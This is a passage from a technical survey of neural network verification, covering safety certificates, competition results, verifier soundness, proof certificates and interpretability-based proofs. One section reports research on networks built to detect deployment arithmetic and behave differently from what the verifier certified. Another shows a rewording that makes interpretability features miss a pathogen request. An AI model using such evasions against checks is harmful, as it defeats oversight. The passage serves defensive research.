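If the system starts inside the set, forward invariance keeps it there after one step, and therefore after every later step. Constraint satisfaction makes all these states acceptable. Computer scientists call such a set an inductive invariant because the argument is a proof by induction. Control engineers call V a safety certificate, and one common type is the barrier function. Definitions of barrier functions vary, and many also limit how fast V may rise inside the set.

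For the robot, V(x) = |x| − 1 meets both conditions. If V(x) ≤ 0, the robot is within 1 metre of the centre line, so it is on the ridge. If it is within 0.5 metres, its next position is 0. If x is between 0.5 and 1, its next position is 2x − 1, which is between 0 and 1, and the same argument holds on the left side by symmetry. A robot that starts within 1 metre of the centre line therefore never falls. The proof only requires checking one step from each state, rather than whole paths.

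The conditions must hold at every state in the set. The function V(x) = |x| − 1.001 differs very little from the valid certificate, but forward invariance fails only when |x| is between 1.0005 and 1.001, which is about one in 2,000 of the states in the set. A test on a few hundred random states would probably miss the fault, even though a robot that starts at 1.0006 eventually falls.

If a system changes continuously instead of in steps, it cannot leave the set without crossing the boundary, so checking the boundary is enough. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a theorem by Mitio Nagumo. At each point on the boundary, some permitted action must move the system along the boundary or back inside. The robot on the ridge moves in jumps, so checking only its boundary would not be enough.

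Wang and colleagues also warn that calling a function a "certificate" does not mean it is easy to check. The argument above took a few lines because the robot has one state variable and V has a simple formula. When V is a neural network, checking it is a separate verification problem.

### Lyapunov functions

A system can stay inside a safe set without ever returning to its target state. For example, a robot that starts at exactly x = 1 stays there forever, which is safe, but it never gets back to the centre line. To prove that a system returns to its target, engineers use a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step until the system reaches the target.

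For the robot, |x| is a Lyapunov function on the states where |x| < 1. Within 0.5 metres of the centre line, the distance drops straight to 0. Further out, it changes from |x| to 2|x| − 1, which is smaller than |x| whenever |x| < 1. At exactly 1 the distance stays the same, so the proof of return does not cover that point.

### Learning the function and checking it

Finding a certificate by hand is difficult for realistic systems. A classical alternative is to divide the state space into a grid and solve an equation numerically at each point. With 100 values per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for two variables but 10^12 for six. Researchers therefore train neural networks to represent the certificate V.

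Yang and colleagues train V to approximate the worst value that a measure of danger will ever reach on the path from each state. For the robot, this measure could be |x| − 2, which is positive once the robot is over the edge. The worst future value is either the present value or the worst value from the next state onwards, whichever is greater:

V(x) = max{h(x), V(next state)},

where h is the measure of danger. Training reduces the difference between the two sides on randomly chosen states. The trained network never satisfies the equation exactly, but it doesn't need to. If constraint satisfaction and forward invariance hold everywhere, the proof is valid, whatever errors remain in the equation.

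Checking forward invariance means looking for a state where V(x) is zero or negative and V at the next state is positive. Yang and colleagues combine V, the controller and the equations of motion into one network that outputs both values, then pass it to a mixed-integer solver, one of the exact region methods. If the solver finds a violation, they add it to the training data, train V further and check it again. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) describes a similar loop, which ends when the checker proves that the learned function's error stays below a chosen limit at every state and time considered. The proof depends only on the final check, so it holds even if the training process is unreliable.

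The solver finds only one counterexample per run, and a freshly trained network usually has many. Yang and colleagues therefore start with a faster search that finds many violations at once, and call the solver only when that search has almost stopped finding any. Verification is still slow. In one of their experiments with four state variables, checking a fairly small network took more than two hours.

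The conditions do not require the safe set to be large, or even to contain any states. A function that equals 1 everywhere meets both conditions, since it is never zero or negative, but it certifies no states as safe. Training on counterexamples tends to shrink the set, because that is an easy way to remove violations, and in some experiments the set vanished. Yang and colleagues counter this by adding a training reward for including acceptable states from which the system enters the set in one step. Anyone who relies on a certificate should check which states it covers as well as whether it is valid.

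A certificate can also protect a system whose main controller nobody has verified. Suppose a large network steers the robot on the ridge, and a small monitor calculates where each proposed move would take the robot. If the next position is within 1 metre of the centre line, the robot makes the move. Otherwise the simple controller u takes over for that second. The robot never falls, provided it starts within 1 metre of the centre line and the equation for the ridge is correct. Wang and colleagues call this a safety filter. They note that switching between controllers can cause jerky motion, so some filters instead choose the safe action closest to the one proposed.

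### Certificates in the 2026 competition

The cersyve benchmark, by Yang and colleagues, is one of two in the 2026 verification competition that come from this kind of work. It contains learned safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. The task in each problem is to determine whether both conditions hold throughout the state space. Three verifiers settled all 12 problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples each. Three others each found six counterexamples but no proofs.

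The second benchmark concerns the Lyapunov stability of a quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. The drone has six state variables, and the combined network has only 275 parameters. Each of the 80 problems covers a ring of states where the Lyapunov function lies between two randomly chosen values.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Verifiers with at least one proof |
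|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 2 |

Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the quadrotor problems, and both settled all 80. By comparison, four verifiers proved at least 15 of the 18 problems for VGG-16, a very large network whose specifications each cover only inputs close to a single photograph.

The quadrotor proofs also depend on an approximation. The quadrotor's equations of motion contain sines and cosines, so the benchmark replaces the equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. The proofs apply to that network, and extending them to the original equations would require a bound on the difference between the two.

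### Controllers over a limited period

Another way to verify a controller is to calculate, for each moment, a set containing every state the system can reach, and check that the set contains only acceptable states. This requires no certificate function, but the proof covers only the time period calculated. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of a yearly comparison of tools for this task. Four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, attempted up to 12 benchmarks. The following table shows a selection.

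| System | State variables | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that follows another car | 6 | 5 seconds | Proof by all four tools |
| Cart stabilised by a rotating weight | 4 | 20 seconds | Proof by three tools |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 second | Proof by three tools, violation found by one |
| Aeroplane | 12 | 2 seconds | Violation found by three tools |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 seconds | Proof by two tools, unknown for one |
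| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 seconds | Proof by one tool, for fewer starting states |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 seconds | Unknown for two tools, one of which has a proof for fewer starting states |

No proof covers more than 20 seconds of operation from all of a benchmark's starting states. JuliaReach proved the docking property for its full 40 seconds, but only with the range of starting speeds cut in half. The controllers are also small, with at most 1,000 units and five hidden layers. Longer periods are harder because the calculation must be repeated for every controller update. The quadrotor's controller updates every tenth of a second, so five seconds involve 50 passes through the network, with the equations of motion in between. If the calculated set at one step includes states the system cannot reach, those states become part of the input to the next. For the docking spacecraft,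 simulated paths look stable, but CORA's calculated set grows until it is useless. A certificate avoids this build-up because only one step has to be checked, but somebody first has to find a valid function.

Dividing the starting states into smaller sets tightens the bounds. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes, while CORA took 33 seconds. JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting ranges one hundredth as wide. Sasaki and colleagues report that the verdicts hardly changed from 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some problems.

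The tools disagree about the single pendulum because they analysed different systems, and each result is correct for its system. In the benchmark, the controller reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its action until the next reading. Three tools proved that this system meets the specification. The fourth, immrax, can only handle a controller that reacts continuously, and with such a controller the pendulum reaches the required range too late.

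Assumptions about how people behave can also change the verdict. In a collision-avoidance benchmark, a network advises a pilot whose aircraft is descending towards another one about 130 feet below. The pilot may follow the advice with a range of accelerations. For an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved that the aircraft stay far enough apart over the period checked if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted range. Both tools also found that the aircraft come too close if the pilot always makes the worst permitted choice.

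## Whether the verifier itself can be trusted

The organisers of the 2026 verification competition marked 1,135 verdicts as wrong. Verifiers are complicated programs, and they contain bugs. Running the network on a claimed counterexample shows whether it is real, but no test this simple exists for a claimed proof.

| Verifier | Errors | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Nearly all it attempted |
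| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on the sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on the sentence classifiers, 4 on three others |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on shifted images of digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Ladner and colleagues count both wrong verdicts and reports of a violation without a valid counterexample as errors. Most of the errors came from corrupted counterexamples produced by the prototype Agate. Without Agate, 180 of about 24,300 verdicts (0.7%) were wrong. The established tools NeuralSAT and nnenum made nearly all their errors on the tiny sentence classifiers. The other five verifiers, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had no recorded errors.

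The one error by the winner, α,β-CROWN, was probably an invalid counterexample rather than a false proof. The official result for that problem is a question mark, because no verifier gave an accepted answer. If α,β-CROWN had claimed a proof, it would have counted as correct, since nobody refuted it.

A proof of a false claim is more dangerous, and the competition normally detects one only if another verifier finds a counterexample. ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. Nobody refuted any of ACT's verdicts, so all 200 counted as correct. ACT may have a better method for these networks or a bug. The benchmark cannot show which, because its designers removed nearly every image with a known counterexample. They warn that it may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

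### Benchmarks with known answers

Two of the 2026 benchmarks avoid this problem by using test cases whose answers are known in advance. For SAT ReLU, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random 3-SAT puzzles with between 2 and 100 variables, 50 with a solution and 50 without. He translated each into a network with one hidden layer, much as Bollig does, and the verifier has to find a solution or prove that there is none. The verifier is wrong if it reports a proof for any of the 50 solvable puzzles or a solution for any of the others.

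Four verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered all 100 puzzles correctly. SuperSimple's 14 errors were all on puzzles that have a solution, so for each it either wrongly reported a proof that no solution existed or submitted an invalid solution. The published results don't show which.

SoundnessBench has planted counterexamples and uses larger networks, with about 1.7 million parameters. α,β-CROWN's developers designed the benchmark, and it is the only one on which their verifier made an error. NeuralSAT made eight errors on it, all on claims that α,β-CROWN had refuted.

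Both benchmarks use only simple operations such as weighted sums, convolutions and ReLUs. A bug in how a verifier bounds the softmax in a transformer would not affect the results, so a good score is weak evidence that ACT's 200 proofs are correct. The 2026 scoring also relied on submitted counterexamples even where the answers were known, though the organisers are considering using the known answers in future.

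### A verifier written by an AI model

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. The name refers to "vibe coding", in which a person describes what a program should do and an AI model writes the code. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer solving and a branch-and-bound solver that runs on graphics processors. It came second, ahead of several tools that researchers had spent many years developing.

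The verifier's 1,161 counterexamples require no trust in its code, because the organisers ran the network on each of them. Its 1,947 proofs have weaker support. The 50 proofs on SAT ReLU agree with the known answers. Other verifiers also proved many of the rest, but some of them use similar methods and could share a mistake. The remaining proofs count as correct because nobody refuted them.

An AI model can therefore write a verifier that performs very well on these benchmarks, with no detected errors. This does not establish that Vibecheck is sound on other networks. Many of the benchmarks had been public for years, so the developers could test the program on them and fix whatever failed. The same limitation applies to handwritten tools.

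### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Even a verifier without bugs can prove a claim that fails when the network runs. Most verifiers reason about a network that calculates with real numbers, whereas the deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. Single precision, a common format, keeps 24 binary digits. From 16,777,216 upwards it can represent only even numbers at first, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Changing the order of addition, which can alter a language model's tokens, then makes a large difference:

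- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

Suppose a unit adds three numbers whose exact sum is 1, and somebody proves that its output is at least 0.5. The proof is valid for real numbers, but the deployed unit may return 0, depending on the order in which the processor adds them.

The verifier's own calculations are also rounded. Careful programs round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the exact value stays inside the interval. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls this theoretical soundness. Practical soundness requires the interval to contain the output that the deployed network actually computes. The paper proves that interval analysis and its variants can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. In the example, a verifier that adds in the second order gets an interval containing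 only 1. This interval is correct for the real-valued network but excludes the 0 that the deployed unit may return.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard took an already trained network and found inputs for which a complete verifier had reported a proof of robustness but the running network changed its answer. They also created networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. Zombori and colleagues reported a similar failure in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021).

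Szász and colleagues extended the attack to the deployment environment by building networks that detect the precision or order of arithmetic operations and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A dishonest supplier could in principle submit such a network for certification, knowing that it would behave differently on the customer's hardware.

The danger is much smaller when the network was honestly trained and the claim holds with some margin. The small network's output never exceeds 1, and claim A allows up to 1.5. Single-precision rounding changes the output by less than a millionth, so it cannot make claim A false. The risk is greater when a classifier's two highest scores are nearly equal.

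A verifier could allow for every possible order of addition, but checking each one separately would take a lot of computation, since there are more than 34 million ways to add just ten numbers two at a time. A standard formula bounds the error for any order without listing them all. The bound is the number of terms, times about 6 × 10^−8, times the sum of their absolute values. For a unit with 3,072 inputs averaging 0.5 and weights averaging 0.02 in size, this gives about 0.006. The true error is usually far smaller, but the verifier has to allow for the full bound, which loosens the bounds in every later layer. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is significantly harder to compute than theoretical soundness.

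Another approach is to verify the running program rather than the mathematical network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents 912 verification problems written in ordinary C code, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and tests eight general-purpose software verifiers on them. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) considers rounding in a method that proves robustness by bounding how fast a network's output can change. PyRAT's developers say its results allow for floating-point error on ordinary processors, but they don't claim this for graphics processors, which PyRAT uses for larger networks.

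### A certificate for claim A

Certificates are a more general remedy for verifier bugs. For ReLU networks, the basic certificate is a list of numbers by which to multiply some inequalities before adding them.

In the small network, let a be the output of the first ReLU and b the output of the second, so that f = a + b. If claim A were false, some input would satisfy all three of these conditions:

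- a + b ≥ 1.5, because the output exceeds the limit
- a ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, the upper line for the first ReLU
- b ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2, the upper line for the second ReLU.

Adding the last two conditions gives a + b ≤ 1. Combining this with the first gives 1.5 ≤ 1, which is impossible, so claim A is true. The certificate is the list of multipliers (1, 1, 1), because the proof uses each condition once.

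A checker can verify this argument mechanically by writing each condition in the form "a sum of variables is at most a constant", applying the multipliers and adding up the columns.

| Multiplier | a | b | x1 | x2 | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The bottom row states that 0 ≤ −0.5. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, gives a checking procedure that needs only three tests:

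1. No multiplier is negative.
2. Every variable's total is exactly 0.
3. The constant's total is below 0.

If a buggy verifier submitted the same multipliers for the false claim B, the first constant would be −0.9 and the total 0.1. The checker would reject the certificate because 0 ≤ 0.1 is not a contradiction.

Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever a finite list of linear inequalities has no solution, there are multipliers that prove it. A verifier that uses linear programming can therefore always produce these multipliers as a certificate when it rules out a case.

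The checker must use exact fractions, or rounding errors could again lead to a false proof being accepted. The verifier may search with floating-point numbers, since the search does not need to be reliable. If the verifier returns 0.999999 instead of 1 as the third multiplier, the total for b is −0.000001 and the checker rejects the certificate, even though claim A is true. The verifier then has to repair the multiplier, but the checker has not accepted a false proof.

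The upper lines are valid only if x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, which also needs proof. The input limits x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 0 add up to x1 − x2 ≤ 1, so a second certificate with multipliers (1, 1) proves the upper limit. A similar certificate proves the lower limit.

### Certificates for large proofs

Branch and bound produces many cases, and each needs its own certificate. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) arranges the cases as a tree. A claim holds for a parent case if it holds for all the smaller cases below it and these cover every possibility. If a buggy verifier splits claim A by the sign of x1 − x2 and then omits the negative half, its certificate for the positive half may be valid, but the checker will reject the proof because the negative branch is still open.

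The size of such a proof depends mainly on the number of cases. Gokavarapu proves that a case with d variables needs at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers. An ACAS Xu network has 610 variables (one for each of the 5 inputs and 5 outputs, and two for each of the 300 ReLUs), so each case needs at most 611 multipliers. Ruling out 1,000 cases would take at most 611,000. The bounds on individual ReLUs need further certificates, which could make the proof many times larger, although cases can share some of them.

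Checking a proof takes less computation than searching for one because the checker performs a fixed series of multiplications and additions for each certificate and doesn't have to choose splits or optimise bounds. But a proof with millions of cases still takes a long time to check. Gokavarapu outlines experiments on the competition's benchmarks but reports no results from them.

Other researchers have built verifiers that produce proofs. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added proof production to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) extended it to verification by abstraction, which replaces the network with a simpler one. NeuralSAT's developers published another method in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*.

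The 2026 competition did not require any of this. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs as a longer-term goal. Such a rule would settle the doubt about ACT's 200 verdicts without anyone needing to find a counterexample.

### Who checks the checker

A checker can have bugs too, but it is small enough that people can prove its code correct. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a system for running programs and proving theorems about them. They argue that this gives stronger independent guarantees than Marabou's own output. It could also let people use network verifiers inside proof assistants, programs that check every step of a mathematical proof.

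A proof assistant could then combine a fact about a network with facts about the rest of a system. In the example of the robot on the ridge, it could combine a verified property of the controller with the equation for the slope. Daggitt (2026) explains why the obvious method fails. That method is to write the network as a function inside the proof assistant, state the property there and call an external verifier to prove it. Just writing down the network may crash the proof assistant, since even networks that engineers consider small can have tens of millions of parameters. PyTorch, which many developers use to build networks, also has more than 3,500 types of operation, and each would need a mathematical definition.

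Checking a certificate also does not establish that the verifier read the specification correctly. A verifier that misreads "less than" can produce a valid proof of the wrong claim. Until 2026, the competition's specification language had no precise syntax and no standard program for reading it. Each team wrote its own program, and these accepted slightly different versions of the language. The new version has a formal grammar and shared programs for reading it, available in several programming languages.

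Even when checked exactly, the certificate for claim A applies only to the mathematical network, which computes with real numbers. The deployed network rounds its results, so covering it would require either adding an allowance for rounding to the certificate's inequalities or bounding the rounding error separately.

### Proving the bounding rules sound

Each certificate is evidence for a single verdict, but researchers can also prove that a verifier's method is sound for every network it processes. A bound-propagation verifier has a rule for each operation, such as the two lines that bound a ReLU from above and below. If every rule is sound, the bounds are sound for any network built from those operations.

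In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) have language models write these rules. One of their examples is HardSigmoid, an activation function that is 0 below −3, 1 above 3 and rises in a straight line between them. They chose it because they knew of no published rule of the type they wanted that was sound for every input range.

A rule for bounding HardSigmoid can easily look right and be wrong. For a ReLU, the line joining the two ends of the graph over an input interval is always an upper bound. For HardSigmoid, the same rule works on the interval from −6 to 0 but fails on the interval from 0 to 6. There the line rises from 0.5 to 1, so at an input of 3 it gives 0.75, while the function has already reached 1. A test that used only negative inputs would miss the fault.

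In Gu and colleagues' system, one model proposes several rules in a restricted mathematical language. A program checks them for errors such as missing brackets and undefined names, and a second model repairs what it can. An SMT solver then tries to prove each rule sound for every range of inputs. If it finds a counterexample, the system measures how far the rule is from being sound and gives the counterexample and the measurement to the first model for its next attempt. The system accepts only rules that the solver has proved sound. For common operations, the rules were about as precise as those experts had written by hand, and the system also found precise rules for complicated operations that had none.

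Vibecheck and this system both use AI models, but confidence in Vibecheck comes from its results on test problems, whereas a rule from this system has a proof that does not depend on the model that wrote it. The proof covers the rule only as a mathematical statement, and a compiler then turns the rule into a program. Users still have to trust the compiler, the SMT solver and the arithmetic of the machine that runs the program.

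## Proofs built on an explanation of how the model works

The verifiers described so far use a network's weights but no explanation of the method the network has learned. Such an explanation can make a proof much shorter. Checking claim A for 8-bit inputs took 65,536 runs of the small network. But ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) is the absolute value of z, so the network computes |x1 − x2|. Two numbers between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, which proves claim A in one line for all real inputs in that range.

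Training rarely produces weights this neat. Suppose it gave

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(1.02x1 − 0.99x2) + ReLU(0.98x2 − 1.01x1).

The explanation that g computes the distance between its inputs is now only approximately true, so a proof must also bound the error. For inputs between 0 and 1, the number entering each ReLU differs from its ideal value by at most 0.03, and a ReLU never increases a difference. The output is therefore within 0.06 of |x1 − x2| and cannot exceed 1.06, which still proves claim A. The true maximum is 1.02, so g is also at most 1.04, but this argument could not prove that.

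Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such explanations by studying a network's weights and internal values. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of this kind into proofs about a model's accuracy. (This is Jason Gross, not the Gross of the model-checking papers discussed earlier.) Each proof consists of a procedure that calculates a number from a model's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any model with the same architecture, this number never exceeds the model's accuracy. The length of a proof is the number of arithmetic operations in its procedure.

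The explanation guides the design of the procedure, but the proof does not assume the explanation is true. The procedure treats whatever the explanation leaves out as having the worst possible effect. A wrong explanation therefore leads to a weak bound rather than a false proof.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward network. The models correctly answer an average of 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

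All the models use much the same method. The attention head concentrates on the larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 40 times as much as 47. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does a direct path from the last number to the output that bypasses the attention head.

The researchers wrote 102 proof procedures that use this explanation to different degrees. The table shows five of them, with the proved accuracy averaged over the 151 models.

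| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the rearrangement described below | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Check combinations of two numbers, with cheaper approximations of attention and the direct path | 2 million | 28.3% |

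The second proof relies on attention being a weighted average. If the model answers 50 for every input made up of 50, a final 20 and copies of either 7 or 12, a convexity argument shows that it also answers 50 for the input 7, 12, 50, 20, which contains both. The proof therefore needs to consider only the largest number, the last number and one other, which gives at most 64^3, or 262,144, combinations. It takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

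The shorter proofs group together all the third numbers that are well below the largest, and assume the worst case for them. They also bound different parts of the model separately, which can greatly lower the accuracy they prove. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, y and z − y, where y is 0 or 10 and z is −1 or 1. The sum always equals z, so its minimum is −1. Minimising the parts separately gives 0 and −11, for a total of −11, as if y could be 0 in one part and 10 in the other. If we first move the average of the second part, −y, into the first, the parts become 0 and z, and the bound is −1. This rearrangement raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

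Gross and colleagues also counted the free quantities that each explanation leaves to be checked, which fall from about a billion for the first proof to about 8,000 for the proofs that use combinations of two numbers. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds tended to be tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely. A guarantee of 70% accuracy is still poor for a model that is right 99.92% of the time, and these are tiny models performing a task that can be defined exactly.

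### Why small unexplained errors add up

The attention pattern in these models comes from multiplying several matrices together. The product is very simple, with its largest component about 620 times the size of the next. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix separately, which takes less computation than multiplying them out. But when they allowed for the worst combination of the small leftover errors, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the resulting accuracy bound useless.

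For example, if 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically around 1. In the worst case they all have the same sign and add up to 100. A proof must allow for 100 unless it adds up the actual errors, which takes computation, or gives a reason why they cannot all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks no short reason exists. If the leftover errors have no structure, better interpretability research will not find such a reason.

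### Explanations of arithmetic

Later studies applied the method to networks whose workings were less obvious. In one task, the network receives two rearrangements of five objects and must predict the result of doing one after the other. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two research teams had already given different explanations of how such networks work.

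In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed. The networks represent a rearrangement by how it shuffles a small set of points, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. In an ideal network of this type, a candidate answer's score depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer, so running the network on one input is enough to check all 14,400.

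The verifier builds this ideal network from the trained one and calculates how far the right answer's score is above the next highest. It then bounds how much the trained network's scores can differ from the ideal network's. If the right answer leads by 5 and these differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the trained network must also give the right answer.

The researchers tested 100 networks. On average, the verifier took 0.75 seconds, while running every input took 2.2 seconds. The verifier proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks, but could not prove any accuracy above 0% for roughly half. Many of the networks where it failed departed from the explanation, for instance by leaving out some of the pairs of points that the calculation needs. A second verifier, based on one of the earlier explanations, proved nothing above 0% for any network.

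A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose one is only weak evidence against it, because whoever turned the informal explanation into a proof may have done so inefficiently. The more common test is to change a network's internal values and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Wu and colleagues ran this test on a network that could not fit the earlier explanation, and the results still supported that explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and judged compact proofs promising. Jaburi had also worked on the group-operation study.

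Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied addition on a clock with 59 hours, where 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had described what enters and leaves the network's ReLU layer but not how the layer does its work. Yip and colleagues discovered that it approximates an integral. Each of its 512 units contributes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and the areas add up to roughly

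(2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

where a and b are the inputs, c is a candidate answer and k is one of a few fixed frequencies. The cosine is largest when c is the correct sum, so that answer gets the highest score.

This explanation lets the researchers bound the layer's error without trying every pair of inputs. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, which limits how far the curve can be from the top of each rectangle. For the four frequencies in their main model, the proved limits on the relative error are between 0.48 and 0.70. A limit below 1 shows that the explanation accounts for some of the layer's behavior, but the actual errors are only 0.03 to 0.05. The limits are loose mainly because some rectangles are too large and others too small. These errors partly cancel, but the researchers found no way to prove how much without heavy computation.

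### Interpreting language models with proofs

People wrote each of these proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a general recipe using a crosscoder, a second network that describes the values at many layers of a model as combinations of one shared list of features. The proof carries an error bound from layer to layer:

new error ≤ K × old error + t.

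Here K limits how much a layer can magnify a difference, and t is the error in predicting one layer's features from the previous layer's. With K = 2 and t = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and about 102 after ten.

The paper's main experiments use a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The recipe gives useful bounds for individual feed-forward layers but none for the whole model. Some of the error arises when several features act on the same unit. If one feature contributes 2 and another −1, the unit returns ReLU(1) = 1, whereas treating the features separately gives ReLU(2) + ReLU(−1) = 2. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder still reproduced the model's values almost as well.

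Two studies from September 2026 use region-based verification to test interpretations of language models. Ladner and Althoff examine sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which researchers use as stand-ins for a model's layers. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the values at one layer as a short list of active features, and a transcoder does the same for the calculation in a feed-forward network. People then label the features and treat them as a description of the model. In one example, the strongest features for a request concern growing a pathogen, but after a slight rewording they concern workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on the features would block the original request and allow the reworded one.

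Such changes were common in all five model families tested. For the GPT-2 autoencoder at its least stable layer, replacing one word with a synonym left roughly eight or nine of the 20 strongest features in place, and paraphrasing the whole sentence left about two. Some other rewording may change even more features, so a guarantee needs a proof that covers the whole region.

Ladner and Althoff combine a layer and its stand-in into one network that outputs the difference between them, then use a verifier to bound that difference. For the autoencoder at GPT-2's first layer, the typical bound is just under 1, about as large as the changes that rewording causes in the model's values. The bounds grow in later layers. Attacks also found larger real differences there, so looseness in the bounds doesn't fully explain the growth.

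Training the stand-in to reduce the verifier's bound cut the proved gap at layer 6 by about 90%. Even then, only 2 to 3 of the 20 strongest features provably persist under every variation in the region. This instability may not come from the stand-in, since GPT-2's own predictions are also sensitive to synonyms. Stable features alone would not be enough, because a stand-in that always showed the same harmless features would be perfectly stable. Even a faithful stand-in may lack a feature for something dangerous. The proofs still cover only one layer at a time.

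*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* applies verification to GPT-2's own attention heads. Other researchers had studied individual inputs and identified two heads in the first layer, 0.1 and 0.10, as "duplicate-token heads", which attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence. The new study took 60 sentences with a repeated name and tried to prove that each head's most-attended token stays the same under every small change to the embeddings.

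| Largest change to each embedding value | Head 0.1: share proved stable | Head 0.10: share proved stable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.7% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 95% |
| 0.002 | 0% | 0% |

The two heads have the same label but very different guarantees. A missing proof does not show that a head is unstable, although on a small test model the method certified about as many cases as attacks had failed to break. The certified regions are also tiny. They cover changes of 0.001 to 0.002, only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The first-layer results are full proofs, but the deeper-layer and next-token results rely on an estimated error.

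### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center accepts estimates in place of proofs. Its approach is based on the presumption of independence (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), which treats quantities as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. For the 10,000 small errors above, this gives a typical total of about 1, whereas a proof has to allow for a total of 100.

An argument of this kind, called a heuristic argument, may need revising when somebody notices another connection, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever people learn later. For example, with random inputs to the small network f, each of the two ReLUs is active half the time. If we presume independence, we estimate that both are active a quarter of the time. Once we notice that the second ReLU's input is exactly the negative of the first's, we revise the estimate to 0, because the two are never active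 together.

Such estimates are attractive mainly because they can handle very rare events. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a detector calls a response catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the model's structure indicates that the conditions are independent, the estimated probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating the three probabilities takes about three million samples, but observing a single catastrophe would take around 10^18. The estimate can be far too low if it misses a connection between the conditions. If all three always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

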